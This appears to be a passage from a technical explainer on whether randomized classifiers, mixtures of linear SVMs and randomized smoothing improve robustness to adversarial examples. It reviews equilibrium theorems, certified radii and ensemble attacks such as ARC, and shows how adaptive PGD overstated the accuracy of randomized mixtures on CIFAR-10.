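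Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also give an example with two lines. Half of the weight is on a positive input at (0, 1), and one sixth is on each of three negative inputs at (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2). With a budget of 1, no line has a risk below 1/3, but a coin toss between two well-chosen lines has a risk of 1/4. Both lines classify the positive input correctly even under attack, and each fails on one of the upper negative inputs. The attacker can move the lowest input to fool either line, but not both at once.

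The threshold argument also gives a classifier with lower risk than this mixture. If the classifier labels an input positive only when both lines do, its risk is 0. If one line is enough, its risk is 1/2. The average of these two risks is 1/4, which is the mixture's risk.

In the most extreme example in the 2023 paper, the only input is a positive one, and the family consists of all lines at distance ε from it. An attacker who can move the input by ε can reach any given line, so each line alone has a risk of 1. But each change works against only one of the infinitely many lines, so choosing the line's direction uniformly at random reduces the risk to 0. The example works only because there are no negative inputs. Any point is on the positive side of more than half of these lines, so most of them would mislabel a negative input, wherever it was. A useful mixture needs boundaries that vary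 enough to require different attacks but still agree on ordinary inputs.

### An attacker who pays for every change

Pinot and colleagues seem to contradict the threshold argument. In 2020 they proved that, for every fixed two-class classifier, some mixture has a lower worst-case score. Their fixed classifiers include the sign of every continuous function, so the result does not depend on limiting them to straight lines.

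The explanation is their attacker. This attacker has a perturbation budget and also pays for changes, so the score is

(error rate under attack) − λ · (penalty),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. The penalty is either the share of inputs that the attacker moves or the average distance of the moves. Pinot and colleagues argue that real attackers have limited resources and want to avoid detection, whereas an attacker without a penalty has no reason to leave any input alone, even when moving it achieves nothing.

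They first prove that this game has no equilibrium if both sides must play fixed strategies. Suppose the penalty is on the number of inputs moved. The attacker moves every correctly labelled input that can cross the boundary, since each one adds an error worth 1 and incurs a penalty of λ. This leaves a strip on the positive side of the boundary that contains only negative inputs the classifier already mislabelled. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip as negative, but then the attack is no longer optimal. Without a penalty, an equilibrium can exist. For example, if the two classes follow bell curves on a line, the attacker can move every input toward the boundary by the full budget without changing which boundary is best.

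The lack of an equilibrium does not in itself show that randomness helps. The defender publishes a classifier before the attacker moves, and there may still be a best fixed classifier to publish. The argument for randomness comes from a separate theorem, which constructs a better mixture from any fixed classifier h₁:

1. Find the best attack on h₁.
2. Find the classifier h₂ that does best against this attack.
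3. Draw h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α.

When the attacker is penalized for the number of moves, the mixture scores lower than h₁ for every α between max(λ, 1 − λ) and 1, even if the attacker adapts to the mixture. This range shrinks to nothing as λ approaches zero, so the theorem does not apply to an attacker limited only by a budget.

Suppose the inputs are at 0 and 1 and the fee is λ = 0.2 for each input the attacker moves. Every fixed classifier has to choose a label for 0.5, so the attacker can always get at least one of the two inputs misclassified by moving it there, and the score is at least (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. Against a coin toss between the thresholds 0.3 and 0.7, each attack succeeds half the time and gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average, so the score is 0.3 and the mixture beats every fixed classifier by this measure. But the error rate is ½ for both the coin toss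 and the threshold 0.3. The coin toss has a lower score only because the fee applies to two moved inputs instead of one.

With other numbers, the fee also reduces errors. If the fee is 0.6, moving the negative input past a fixed threshold of 0.3 still gains the attacker 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Against the coin toss, an attack would gain 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the attacker does not attack and the error rate drops to zero. If the fee is 0.2 and the threshold 0.3 is chosen with probability 0.9, attacking the positive input would succeed only 10% of the time, which is not worth the fee. Attacking the negative input succeeds 90% of the time, so the overall error rate is 45%. The theorem covers this second case because α is greater than 1 − λ.

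In general, suppose a mixture mislabels an input with probability a before an attack and b after the best one. With a fee of λ for moving the input, its score is

max(a, b − λ),

whereas the average score of the threshold rules h_t is

a + (1 − λ)(b − a).

The two scores are equal when λ = 0. For λ between 0 and 1, the mixture's score is lower whenever b − a lies strictly between 0 and 1. The attacker incurs the same penalty against a mixture as against a fixed rule, but the attack is less likely to succeed. So the penalty explains why the two theorems are compatible.

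A drawing in the 2020 paper illustrates the benefit of mixing without using a penalty. In it, the attacker wins with 8 points against the original boundary, 7 after training against the attack, and 6.5 on average against a mixture of two classifiers. If these counts are complete, the threshold argument applies to them. The mixture's 6.5 is the average for two fixed rules, each of which loses a whole number of points, so one of them loses at most 6. (The paper also reports gains from mixtures of neural networks on images.)

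Randomizing the threshold alone can therefore deter attackers if an attack takes significant effort or could lead to a significant loss. A spammer can reword a message by script with very little effort, but may lose a lot if a failed attempt gets an account blocked.

### Choosing whether to attack

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) studies attackers who decide whether an attack is worthwhile. The defender chooses between an accurate classifier and a more robust one. Under certain conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium in which both sides randomize. Each side's probabilities make the other indifferent between its two options.

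For example, suppose an accurate classifier labels 95% of ordinary inputs and 20% of attacked inputs correctly, and a robust one labels 90% and 70% correctly. Both cost the same to run, and an attack costs half of what a success is worth. The defender then uses the accurate classifier 40% of the time, so attacks succeed with probability 0.4 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 0.3 = 0.5 and break even. The attacker alters about 9% of all inputs. The defender would always use the accurate classifier if attacks were rarer, and the robust one if they were more common.

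The cost estimates drive these probabilities. If an attack really costs 40% of a success, the same defense makes attacking worthwhile every time.

### Equilibria when both sides randomize

Meunier and colleagues proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that the order of moves does not matter if both sides can randomize and the attacker is limited only by a budget. The lowest risk that the defender can guarantee, or at least approach, by moving first equals the highest risk that the attacker can guarantee by moving first. The theorem requires the loss to be bounded and to satisfy a continuity condition. The 0-or-1 error meets both requirements for classifiers with continuous scores if a score of exactly zero counts as an error.

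An optimal attack always exists, and there are mixtures whose risk is as close to the optimum as desired, even if no mixture reaches it. The game therefore always has approximate equilibria.

The game of Rota Bulò and colleagues required each side's cost to be quasi-convex in its own choices. Here the expected error is linear in the defender's probabilities of picking each classifier and in the attacker's probabilities of picking each altered input, however irregularly the error depends on the classifiers' weights.

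Randomizing helps an attacker who has to commit before the defender does, but not one who already knows the defender's mixture, because a single best change to each input is then enough. Meunier and colleagues show this with a negative input of weight ½ at 0, positive inputs of weight ¼ at −1 and 1, and a budget of 1. One classifier labels everything below −½ positive, and the other labels everything above ½ positive. Each has an adversarial risk of 1, and choosing between them by coin toss has a risk of ¾. If the attacker always moves the negative input to 1, the defender can lower the risk to ½ by always using the first classifier. If the attacker instead moves it to −1 or 1 at random, neither classifier has a risk below ¾.

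This is an equilibrium only within a family of two classifiers. A fixed rule that labels every input negative has a risk of ½, which is lower than the mixture's. So a randomized equilibrium can exist even when the defender doesn't need randomness.

With two classes and an unrestricted choice of classifier, the defender does not need to randomize. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite proofs by Pydi and Jog and by Awasthi and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, some fixed classifier attains the lowest possible adversarial risk. In the simple case of inputs at 0 and 1, if the defender always uses the threshold 0.3 and the attacker always moves both inputs to 0.5, neither can gain by changing strategy.

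Randomness can still help a defender who learns from one case at a time. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) describes a problem in which people can alter their features and the learner has to find the one correct rule among Δ candidates. An adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least Δ − 1 mistakes, but a learner who picks at random from the rules that are still possible makes at most log Δ mistakes on average. With 1,000 candidates, the adversary can force at least 999 mistakes from a deterministic learner, while the random learner averages at most ten. These mistakes happen during learning, so the result does not conflict with the threshold argument, which is about finished classifiers.

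### Fixing the draws in advance

A designer who cannot calculate p(x) exactly can estimate it by drawing many boundaries once and storing them. Ahmadi and colleagues prove in *Distributional Adversarial Loss* how well a majority vote over such stored draws performs. Their theorem assumes that the attacker can choose from a finite set of K versions of each input. The designer picks a margin η below ½ and a small failure probability δ, and makes

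(100/η²) · log(K/δ)

draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's adversarial risk is then at most δ plus the share of inputs that the original mixture loses with probability ½ − η or more.

Suppose a random draw mislabels each of the K possible versions of an input with probability below ½ − η. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that at least half of n independent draws mislabel a given version is at most exp(−2η²n). The probability that the attacker finds any version that fools the vote is therefore at most K exp(−2η²n). The number of draws needed to keep this bound at a given level grows only with the logarithm of K, so even a large set of possible attacks is manageable.

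For a spam filter with 1,000 word features and an attacker who can change up to two words, K is 500,501. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 177,000 draws. Its constant of 100 is larger than necessary, and applying Hoeffding's inequality directly gives the same guarantee with about 1,120 draws.

If features are continuous, K is infinite and the theorem does not apply as stated. For linear SVMs, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bounds from standard learning theory apply instead. With a number of draws proportional to d/η², where d is the number of features, the share of stored hyperplanes that label x positive is likely to be within η of p(x) for all inputs x at once.

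The vote's performance relative to the mixture depends on how the mixture's errors are distributed. The mixture of three lines loses each input with probability 1/3, so for any η below 1/6 the theorem guarantees that the vote's risk is at most δ. The coin toss between 0.3 and 0.7 loses each input with probability 1/2, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If a mixture lost every input with probability 0.6, a vote over many stored draws would almost certainly lose them all, and the designer would need a threshold other than 1/2.

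Ahmadi and colleagues also tested stored randomness in neural networks with random filters, trained on CIFAR images. They trained a separate network for each set of filters, rather than only storing the draws after training. A vote over 11 such networks labelled 63.0% of images correctly under a standard attack called PGD, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws. Under AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that is normally stronger than PGD, the figures rose to 67.0% and 65.9%. This suggests that the attacks were not well adapted to these classifiers, so neither pair of figures is a reliable estimate of worst-case accuracy. Both systems vote, so the test also provides little evidence about the value of drawing a single classifier at random.

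### More than two classes

The threshold argument needs there to be only two labels, because then one number, p(x), describes the whole distribution. With three labels, randomness can beat every fixed classifier even if the attacker has only a budget. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues analyze an example by García Trillos and colleagues with three equally common inputs, each from a different class. The attacker can move any two of them to the same point, but not all three. Inputs at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2 have this property if the budget is 1.1.

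A fixed classifier must give the midpoint of each side one label, so it can protect at most one of the two inputs at its ends. Since every pair of inputs shares a side, it can protect at most one input in total, and its risk is at least 2/3. A randomized classifier can choose between two inputs' labels with equal probability wherever an attacker can move both inputs to the same point. It then misclassifies each attacked input half the time, so its risk is ½.

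Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study multiclass problems with discrete data and conclude that randomization can be crucial to robustness in that setting. A single linear SVM has only two labels, but a system that combines several SVMs to sort inputs into three or more classes may benefit from randomization.

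## Does adding random noise give a linear classifier a provable guarantee?

A designer can add random noise to many copies of an input, take the classifier's majority vote over them, and prove that no small change to the input will alter the result. For a linear SVM, this proof covers changes up to exactly the input's distance from the boundary, which the designer can calculate without noise. A vote over normally distributed weights also adds nothing, because it gives the same boundary as the mean weights.

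### Randomized smoothing

The randomized SVMs described so far draw a random boundary. Randomized smoothing keeps the boundary fixed and randomizes the input instead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, which they call the base classifier:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of the input.
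2. Record the label that the base classifier gives to this noisy copy, and repeat with new noise.
3. Output the most frequent label.

With unlimited repetitions, the same input always gets the same label, so the smoothed classifier is a fixed classifier.

Let p be the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. For two classes, Cohen and colleagues prove that no change with an ℓ2 length below

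R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. R is the certified radius. If σ is 0.5 and 97.7% of the copies get the same label, R is 1.0.

The proof works out how many votes a change δ can cost. The noisy copies of x and of x + δ form two bell-shaped clouds whose centers are δ apart. The designer knows only that the base classifier labels a share p of the first cloud correctly. In the worst case, all its errors are at points that are relatively more likely in the second cloud than in the first. The ratio of the two densities at a point z is proportional to exp(δ·z/σ²), which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst base classifier is therefore linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ. It labels the copies of x + δ correctly with probability

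Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which is above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

This worst classifier can occur, so p and σ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) derives the same half-space and emphasizes the practical advantage that the certificate works for any classifier without modification, because it depends on the base classifier only through p.

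### Why a linear SVM gains nothing

If the base classifier is a linear SVM, adding a noise vector r to the input changes the score from f(x) to f(x) + w·r. The term w·r is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the share of copies labelled positive is

Φ( f(x) / (σ‖w‖) ).

This is above ½ exactly when f(x) is positive. The smoothed SVM therefore has the same boundary as the original one. The winning share is p = Φ(|f(x)|/(σ‖w‖)), and the certified radius is

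R = σ · |f(x)|/(σ‖w‖) = |f(x)|/‖w‖.

The noise level cancels, leaving the exact distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove both results in an appendix.

The earlier SVM gives each of 784 pixels the weight 1/28, so an image with score 1.4 lies 1.4 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, Φ(2.8) = 99.7% of the noisy copies keep the original label, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4. The noise vector typically has length 14, ten times the distance to the boundary, but the effects of the noise in individual pixels on the score mostly cancel.

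For most base classifiers, the certified radius is smaller than the true radius because the proof must hold for the worst-case classifier. A linear SVM is that worst case, so its certified radius equals its true radius.

The boundary also stays the same for other kinds of noise, as long as r and −r are equally likely. The term w·r is then as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so more copies fall on the original side than on the other, or in some cases equal numbers fall on each.

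Adding noise during training is different because it can change an SVM's boundary. Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy images because a network trained only on clean ones may not recognize noisy copies. For an SVM, as in the randomized prediction game, noise in an example exactly on the margin raises the average hinge loss as much as robust training with an ℓ2 budget of about 0.4σ. But for badly misclassified examples, the increase from noise is close to zero, while robust training adds the full penalty. Noisy training is therefore only a rough substitute for robust training, and it still produces a fixed boundary.

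### The cost of estimating the vote

A real system has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence. For the image at distance 1.4, if the sample matches the true share, this gives:

| Noise σ | True vote share | Radius from the true share | Radius from 100,000 copies |
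| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | almost exactly 100% | 1.4 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 1.4 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 91.9% | 1.4 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 61.0% | 1.4 | 1.34 |

With σ = 0.1, all the noisy copies get the same label, but a unanimous sample of this size cannot certify a radius of more than about 3.8σ. For a linear SVM, smoothing therefore takes 100,000 predictions instead of one division, and it certifies a radius slightly or much smaller than the one the division gives.

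Predicting a label without a certificate takes far fewer copies, but the system must abstain if the vote is too close. With 100 copies and the same 0.1% error limit, a label needs at least 67 votes. Suppose an attacker moves the image 1.3 toward the boundary, leaving it 0.1 away on the correct side. On average, only 58% of copies then get the correct label, and the system abstains about 96% of the time, although the original SVM would have labelled the image correctly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can exploit these abstentions.

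Smoothing can also understate a classifier's robustness when the attacker's budget is measured in a norm other than ℓ2. For images with 784 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1.4 guarantees protection only against changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. That limit is exact for the SVM with equal weights, but the SVM with all its weight on one pixel can withstand changes of up to 1.4 per pixel, 28 times as large.

Different noise levels for different features can close this gap. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, prove that if feature i has noise with standard deviation σᵢ, the smoothed label is safe against every change for which

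√( sum of (δᵢ/σᵢ)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p).

For the one-pixel SVM, noise of 0.5 on the important pixel and 100 on all the others leaves p at 99.7% but certifies changes of up to about 1.39 per pixel. However, the designer has to know which pixel matters to choose this noise, and anyone who knows the weights can calculate the distance of 1.4 directly.

### A vote over random weights

The same symmetry argument applies when the noise is in the weights. An input's score varies symmetrically around its average, so more than half of the draws label the input positive exactly when its average score is positive. A majority vote over unlimited draws from N(μ, Σ) therefore has the same decision boundary as the classifier with the average weights μ, whatever the covariance matrix Σ. Correlated weights, or large variances for some weights and none for others, change how close the vote is but not which label wins.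 An attacker needs only the average weights to find the shortest path from an input to this boundary.

With the filter whose average weights are 2, 1 and −2, the vote approaches this limit as the number of draws grows. A single draw stops the disguised spam message 28% of the time. A vote of 11 independent draws stops it about 6% of the time, and a vote of 101 draws less than once in 100,000 times. Voting also removes the false alarms on the legitimate message that contains only "meeting".

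The result requires a distribution that is symmetric around its mean, as every normal distribution is. The mixture of three lines in the previous section lacks this symmetry, and its majority vote does better than any single line.

### Requiring more or less than half the votes

The threshold rule from the previous section instead labels an input positive only if more than a share t of the draws do. For Gaussian weights, with the constant b treated as the weight of an extra feature, the condition is

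μ·x > Φ⁻¹(t) · √(xᵀΣx).

Multiplying x by a positive number multiplies both sides by that number, so the positive region is a cone with its tip at the origin of the space that includes the extra feature. The actual inputs lie in the flat slice where the extra feature equals 1, and the cone usually meets this slice in a curved boundary. If only b is random, the right-hand side is constant across the slice, and the boundary is a hyperplane parallel to the mean boundary.

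The cone is easiest to picture if b is always zero and every other weight varies independently with standard deviation τ. The condition then becomes

cos(angle between x and μ) > Φ⁻¹(t) · τ/‖μ‖.

The positive region contains every input within a certain angle of the average weight vector. For t = ½, that angle is 90°. A larger t narrows the cone, and if the right-hand side reaches 1, no input is classified as positive.

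For the earlier image of length 10 with an average score of 1.4, ‖μ‖ = 1 and τ = 1/28. The distance to the boundary depends on the required share:

| Votes required for a positive label | Angle of the cone | Distance for a positive image, score 1.4 | Distance for a negative image, score −1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| more than 10% | 92.6° | 1.85 | 0.95 |
| more than 50% | 90° | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| more than 90% | 87.4° | 0.95 | 1.85 |

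For these two images, changing the share only transfers protection from one class to the other. Shifting a flat boundary by 0.45 has the same effect. The curvature matters more when inputs differ greatly in length, because the score of a longer input varies more between draws.

### One noisy prediction at a time

Without a vote, the classifier adds noise once and outputs the resulting label. The probability of an error then rises gradually as the attacker moves the input, much like the error curve for Gaussian weights. For the image at distance 1.4 and σ = 0.5:

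| Length of the attack | Vote over unlimited copies | Error rate of one noisy prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | correct | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | correct | 3.6% |
| 1.0 | correct | 21% |
| 1.3 | correct | 42% |
| 1.5 | wrong | 58% |
| 2.0 | wrong | 88% |

The single prediction is worse than the vote until the attack reaches the boundary, and better afterwards. Whether this helps on average follows from rewriting the noisy score:

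w·(x + r) + b = w·x + (b + w·r).

Adding noise to the input of a linear SVM has the same effect as randomizing the bias b. As the previous section showed, some fixed value of b does at least as well as a random one against an attacker limited only by a budget. This argument does not apply to noise in the weights, which also rotates the boundary.

### Bounds on how fast the output can change

Pinot and colleagues studied single noisy predictions in their 2021 paper. They call a randomized classifier robust if any change to the input within the budget ε changes the distribution of the output label by at most a fixed amount γ. One of their measures of this change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With two labels, this is |p(x) − p(x′)|, where p(x) is the probability that x gets a positive label and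 x′ is the changed input.

An attack can then raise the probability of an error on any input by at most γ, so

adversarial risk ≤ ordinary risk + γ.

To find γ, they use the data processing inequality, which states that passing two distributions through the same function cannot make them easier to tell apart. The labels of the noisy copies of x and x′ therefore differ no more than the two clouds of copies themselves. For Gaussian noise, this gives

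γ = 2Φ( ε/(2σ) ) − 1.

A linear SVM reaches this limit when an attack moves an input from ε/2 on one side of the boundary to ε/2 on the other, so the formula cannot be improved for linear models in general. With ε = σ = 0.5, γ is 38 percentage points. Raising σ to 2 lowers γ to 10 points, but a single noisy prediction on the unaltered image at distance 1.4 is then wrong 24% of the time. A small γ alone does not show that a classifier is good, since one that ignores the input and guesses at random has a γ of zero.

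The bound is loose for inputs far from the boundary. In the table above, an attack of length 0.5 raises the error rate from 0.3% to 3.6%, whereas the bound allows almost 39%. Pinot and colleagues also derive a bound from the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order β above 1:

adversarial risk ≤ ( e^γ · ordinary risk )^((β−1)/β), with γ = βε²/(2σ²).

(The printed theorem has 2σ in the denominator, but its proof gives 2σ².) For this image with β = 3.5, the upper bound on the error rate is 4.9%. The worst-case formula of Cohen and colleagues gives 3.6%, which is exactly the linear SVM's error rate.

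Total variation also gives a guarantee for the vote. If the most likely label leads the other by at least 2γ, no attack within the budget can change the most likely label. For the same image, this certifies a radius of only 0.67, less than half the true distance. The method cannot certify a radius of more than about 1.35σ, however small the error rate. These bounds are useful because they hold for any classifier that receives noisy inputs, but for a linear SVM the designer can calculate the exact error rate and distance.

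### Where smoothing does help

Smoothing is useful for nonlinear base classifiers, such as neural networks and kernel SVMs, because an input's exact distance to their decision boundary is usually hard to compute. The vote can also outweigh small pockets of wrong labels near an input, so the smoothed boundary can be more robust than the original. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Recent work adapts the noise to the data. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses a noise level for each input and uses a second smoothed classifier to certify that nearby inputs get the same level. On CIFAR-10, it correctly certifies 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% more images at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 than earlier methods with input-dependent noise, and takes about 60% more computation per prediction than standard smoothing. Hong and colleagues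 report a much larger gain at a radius of 2.25, from 23% to 65% of CIFAR-10 images, by choosing the noise for each pixel. But they compute this noise from the clean image. A system under attack receives only the altered image and may choose different noise, so the result does not establish that a deployed classifier would be robust. Their version with the same noise pattern for the whole data set avoids this problem, but improves the certified radius only modestly.

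## What happens when the attacker knows the distribution or can try repeatedly?

An attacker who knows the distribution can work out which change to an input fools the largest share of the classifiers drawn from it. Keeping the distribution secret only delays this, because anyone who can submit enough inputs can estimate it from the returned labels. Nobody can know the next draw in advance, but if the system makes a fresh draw for every prediction, the attacker can keep trying until the input fools one.

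### The strongest attack on a mixture

Suppose the attacker knows all M hyperplanes of a mixture and their probabilities. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, show that finding the best attack on an input then comes down to a search over finitely many regions. For two classes it works like this:

1. List every subset of the M hyperplanes.
2. For each subset, find the smallest change that makes all its members mislabel the input.
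3. Discard the subsets for which this change exceeds the budget.
4. Of the remaining subsets, pick the one with the highest total probability and make its change.

Step 2 is a convex problem because each member mislabels the inputs on one side of its hyperplane, and the overlap of several such half-spaces is convex. A standard solver therefore finds the nearest point in that overlap.

A spammer needs three word changes to fool both of the spam filters A and B: misspelling "cheap", misspelling "pills" and adding "meeting". With a budget of three words, a coin toss between the filters therefore no longer stops the message at all. For the positive input in the earlier example with three lines, the search gives:

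| Lines to fool | Shortest change | Error rate of the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| any one | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| any two | 1.2 | 2/3 |
| all three | impossible | – |

The number of subsets is 2^M, which is 32 for five hyperplanes, about a million for 20 and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Perdomo and Singer prove that the problem is NP-hard when the number of classifiers can grow with the number of features. NP-hardness is weak protection because it concerns the hardest cases. If some change within the budget fools every member, the attacker can find it without listing subsets, by minimizing the average of max(0, y·f(x + δ)) over the members. This average is convex and reaches zero only when no member gives the correct label a positive score.

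A continuous distribution can be easier to attack than a long list. For Gaussian weights with mean μ and covariance Σ, at least a share s of draws mislabel x when

−y·μ·x ≥ Φ⁻¹(s) · √(xᵀΣx).

For s of ½ or more, the inputs that satisfy this condition form a convex set. The attacker can find the nearest such input, then use binary search to find the largest s achievable within the budget.

Perdomo and Singer tested their attack on five linear SVMs that tell the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2 apart. They blanked a random 75% of the pixels in each SVM's training data, so the SVMs relied on mostly different pixels. With three classes and five SVMs, the exact search covers 3⁵ = 243 regions. On 100 test images that all five had labelled correctly, and with an ℓ2 budget of 1.3, the results were:

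| Attack | Average accuracy of the five SVMs | Accuracy of the most resistant SVM for each image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best attack on a single SVM | 80% | 100% |
| Attack on the average of the five | 31.4% | 55% |
| Exact search | 12% | 30% |
| Random choice among several exact attacks | 13.4% | 16.8% |

The first column of figures is also the accuracy of a system that draws one of the five SVMs with equal probability. An evaluator who attacked only their average would have reported 31.4% accuracy instead of 12%. The last attack matters only if the defender can still change the probabilities after the attacker has committed to a strategy.

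### Why averaging gradients can mislead

Exact search is rarely practical for neural networks, so evaluators use projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the budget. For a randomized classifier, evaluators usually adapt PGD by averaging the loss over the possible draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. The resulting attack on a mixture is called adaptive PGD.

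For a mixture of linear classifiers with probabilities αᵢ and the usual logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), the averaged gradient is

−y · (sum of αᵢλᵢwᵢ),

where λᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for members that are closer to an error. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, point out what this means. Every step is a step against a single linear classifier whose weights are a blend of the members' weights, and the mixture may contain no such classifier.

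The three lines show how badly this can fail. The positive input at the origin is equally far from all of them, so the three λᵢ are equal. Because the three normals also add up to zero, the averaged gradient is zero. An attack that starts at the origin therefore never moves, and the evaluator records an accuracy of 100% on this input. Yet the budget is 1, and a step slightly longer than 0.6 toward any of the lines is enough to make a third of the draws misclassify the input.

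Starting from a random point near the origin would get this attack moving, but that fails if the mixture contains only two of the three lines, each with probability ½. Within the budget, the average logistic loss is then highest at the point midway between the two normals, at distance 1. Each line requires u·x to exceed 0.6 for an error, and u·x is only 0.5 for both at this point, so neither line makes one. Moving straight toward one line causes errors on half of the draws but leaves the other line further away than before. The average loss there is 0.600, compared with 0.644 at the midway point. An attack that maximizes this loss perfectly, from any starting point, therefore reports an accuracy of 100% when the true accuracy is 50%.

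Dbouk and Shanbhag propose an attack called ARC that counts errors instead of averaging losses. For linear classifiers it goes through the members once, from the most to the least probable:

1. Calculate the member's distance from the input and the shortest direction to its boundary.
2. If the boundary is within the budget, add enough of this direction to the current change to fool the member, and rescale the result to length ε.
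3. Keep the new change unless it raises the mixture's expected accuracy.

This takes M steps instead of 2^M. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if all members label an input correctly and some change within the budget fools at least one of them, ARC finds such a change, though not necessarily the best one. For neural networks, ARC replaces each network with a linear approximation around the current input, takes a small step and repeats.

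### The CIFAR-10 claim and its re-examination

The best-known evidence for mixtures came from a 2020 paper by Pinot and colleagues. They trained one network on attacked images (adversarial training) and a second on images altered to fool the first. The mixture used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, its accuracy under adaptive PGD was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. Its accuracy on unaltered images was slightly lower (0.80 against 0.83). The simulated attacker knew both networks and their exact probabilities, so the test met the standards of the time.

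Dbouk and Shanbhag trained their own mixtures with the same method and attacked them with both adaptive PGD and ARC. They chose the probabilities that did best under adaptive PGD, about 0.9 for the first network, and kept them for ARC. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the accuracies on CIFAR-10 included:

| Network type | First network alone | Mixture under adaptive PGD | Mixture under ARC |
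| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

The mixture looked up to 15 points better than adversarial training but was actually three to five points worse. The same reversal occurred for the two other network types they tested and on three other image collections. When they varied the probabilities and measured with ARC, using only the first network was always best. Giving adaptive PGD ten random restarts did not expose the problem. For ResNet-20, the mixture's measured accuracy even rose from 61.10% to 62.95%.

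A simple calculation would have shown that something was wrong without a new attack. According to their 2023 paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, the second network in such a mixture has an adversarial risk of 1, meaning an attacker can fool it on every image. PGD fools the first ResNet-20 on 54.3% of images, and on each of these the attacker can make the mixture err with probability at least 0.9. On the other 45.7%, the attacker can fool the second network, which gives an error probability of at least 0.1. The mixture's error rate under attack is therefore at least 0.9 × 54.3% + 0.1 × 45.7% = 53.5%. Its accuracy is at most 46.5%, so the measured 61.1% could not have been correct. If Pinot and colleagues' second network was equally vulnerable, the same calculation limits their mixture's accuracy to at most 0.45, below the reported 0.55.

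Their theorem survives all this, since it concerns an attacker who incurs a penalty for changing inputs, and these tests had no penalty.

Attacking one member at a time can understate how vulnerable a mixture is. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested a mixture of three networks from DVERGE, a training method that gives each network different weaknesses. PGD against one network fooled that network every time but left each of the others correct about 87% of the time, which would give the mixture an accuracy of about 58%. Adaptive PGD lowered the accuracy to 43.4% and ARC lowered it to 14.9%, so for most images there must have been a single change that fooled several networks at once.

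### What a mixture can achieve at best

The 2023 paper derives limits that depend only on the members' own adversarial risks. If these are η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M, then for any choice of probabilities

smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3, …, η_M/M ≤ mixture's risk ≤ η_M.

The upper limit means that a mixture is never worse than its worst member. If all M members have the same risk η, the lower limit is η/M, which the mixture reaches only if each change fools only one member. For the three lines, the lower limit is 0.6/3 = 1/5, while the actual risk is 1/3.

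If the first member has some robustness but the others fail on every input, the lower limit on the mixture's risk becomes the smaller of η₁ and 1/M. Such a mixture can beat its first member only if it has more than 1/η₁ members. In the 2022 tests with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, the first ResNet-20 had a measured risk of 37.6%, so a mixture whose other members had no robustness would have needed at least three members to beat it. The tested mixture had two, yet its accuracy under adaptive PGD was 69.2%, compared with 62.4% for the first network alone. The ARC attack lowered the mixture's accuracy to 55.4%.

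The risk is also a convex, piecewise linear function of the probabilities, so the probabilities are easy to choose once the members are trained. For three members, the designer need only compare ten options: one member alone (three ways), two with probability ½ each (three ways), one with ½ and the others with ¼ each (three ways), or all three with ⅓ each. For larger mixtures, a step-by-step method starts from equal probabilities and shifts probability away from the members that the current attack fools most. The proof that this method converges assumes the attack is always the strongest possible, which ARC does not guarantee.

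Dbouk and Shanbhag built a training method, BARRE, on these results:

1. Train the first network adversarially.
2. Start the next network as a copy of the last one, and train it on images that attack the whole mixture, including the new network itself.
3. Readjust the probabilities at intervals during this training.
4. Repeat until the mixture has the desired number of members.

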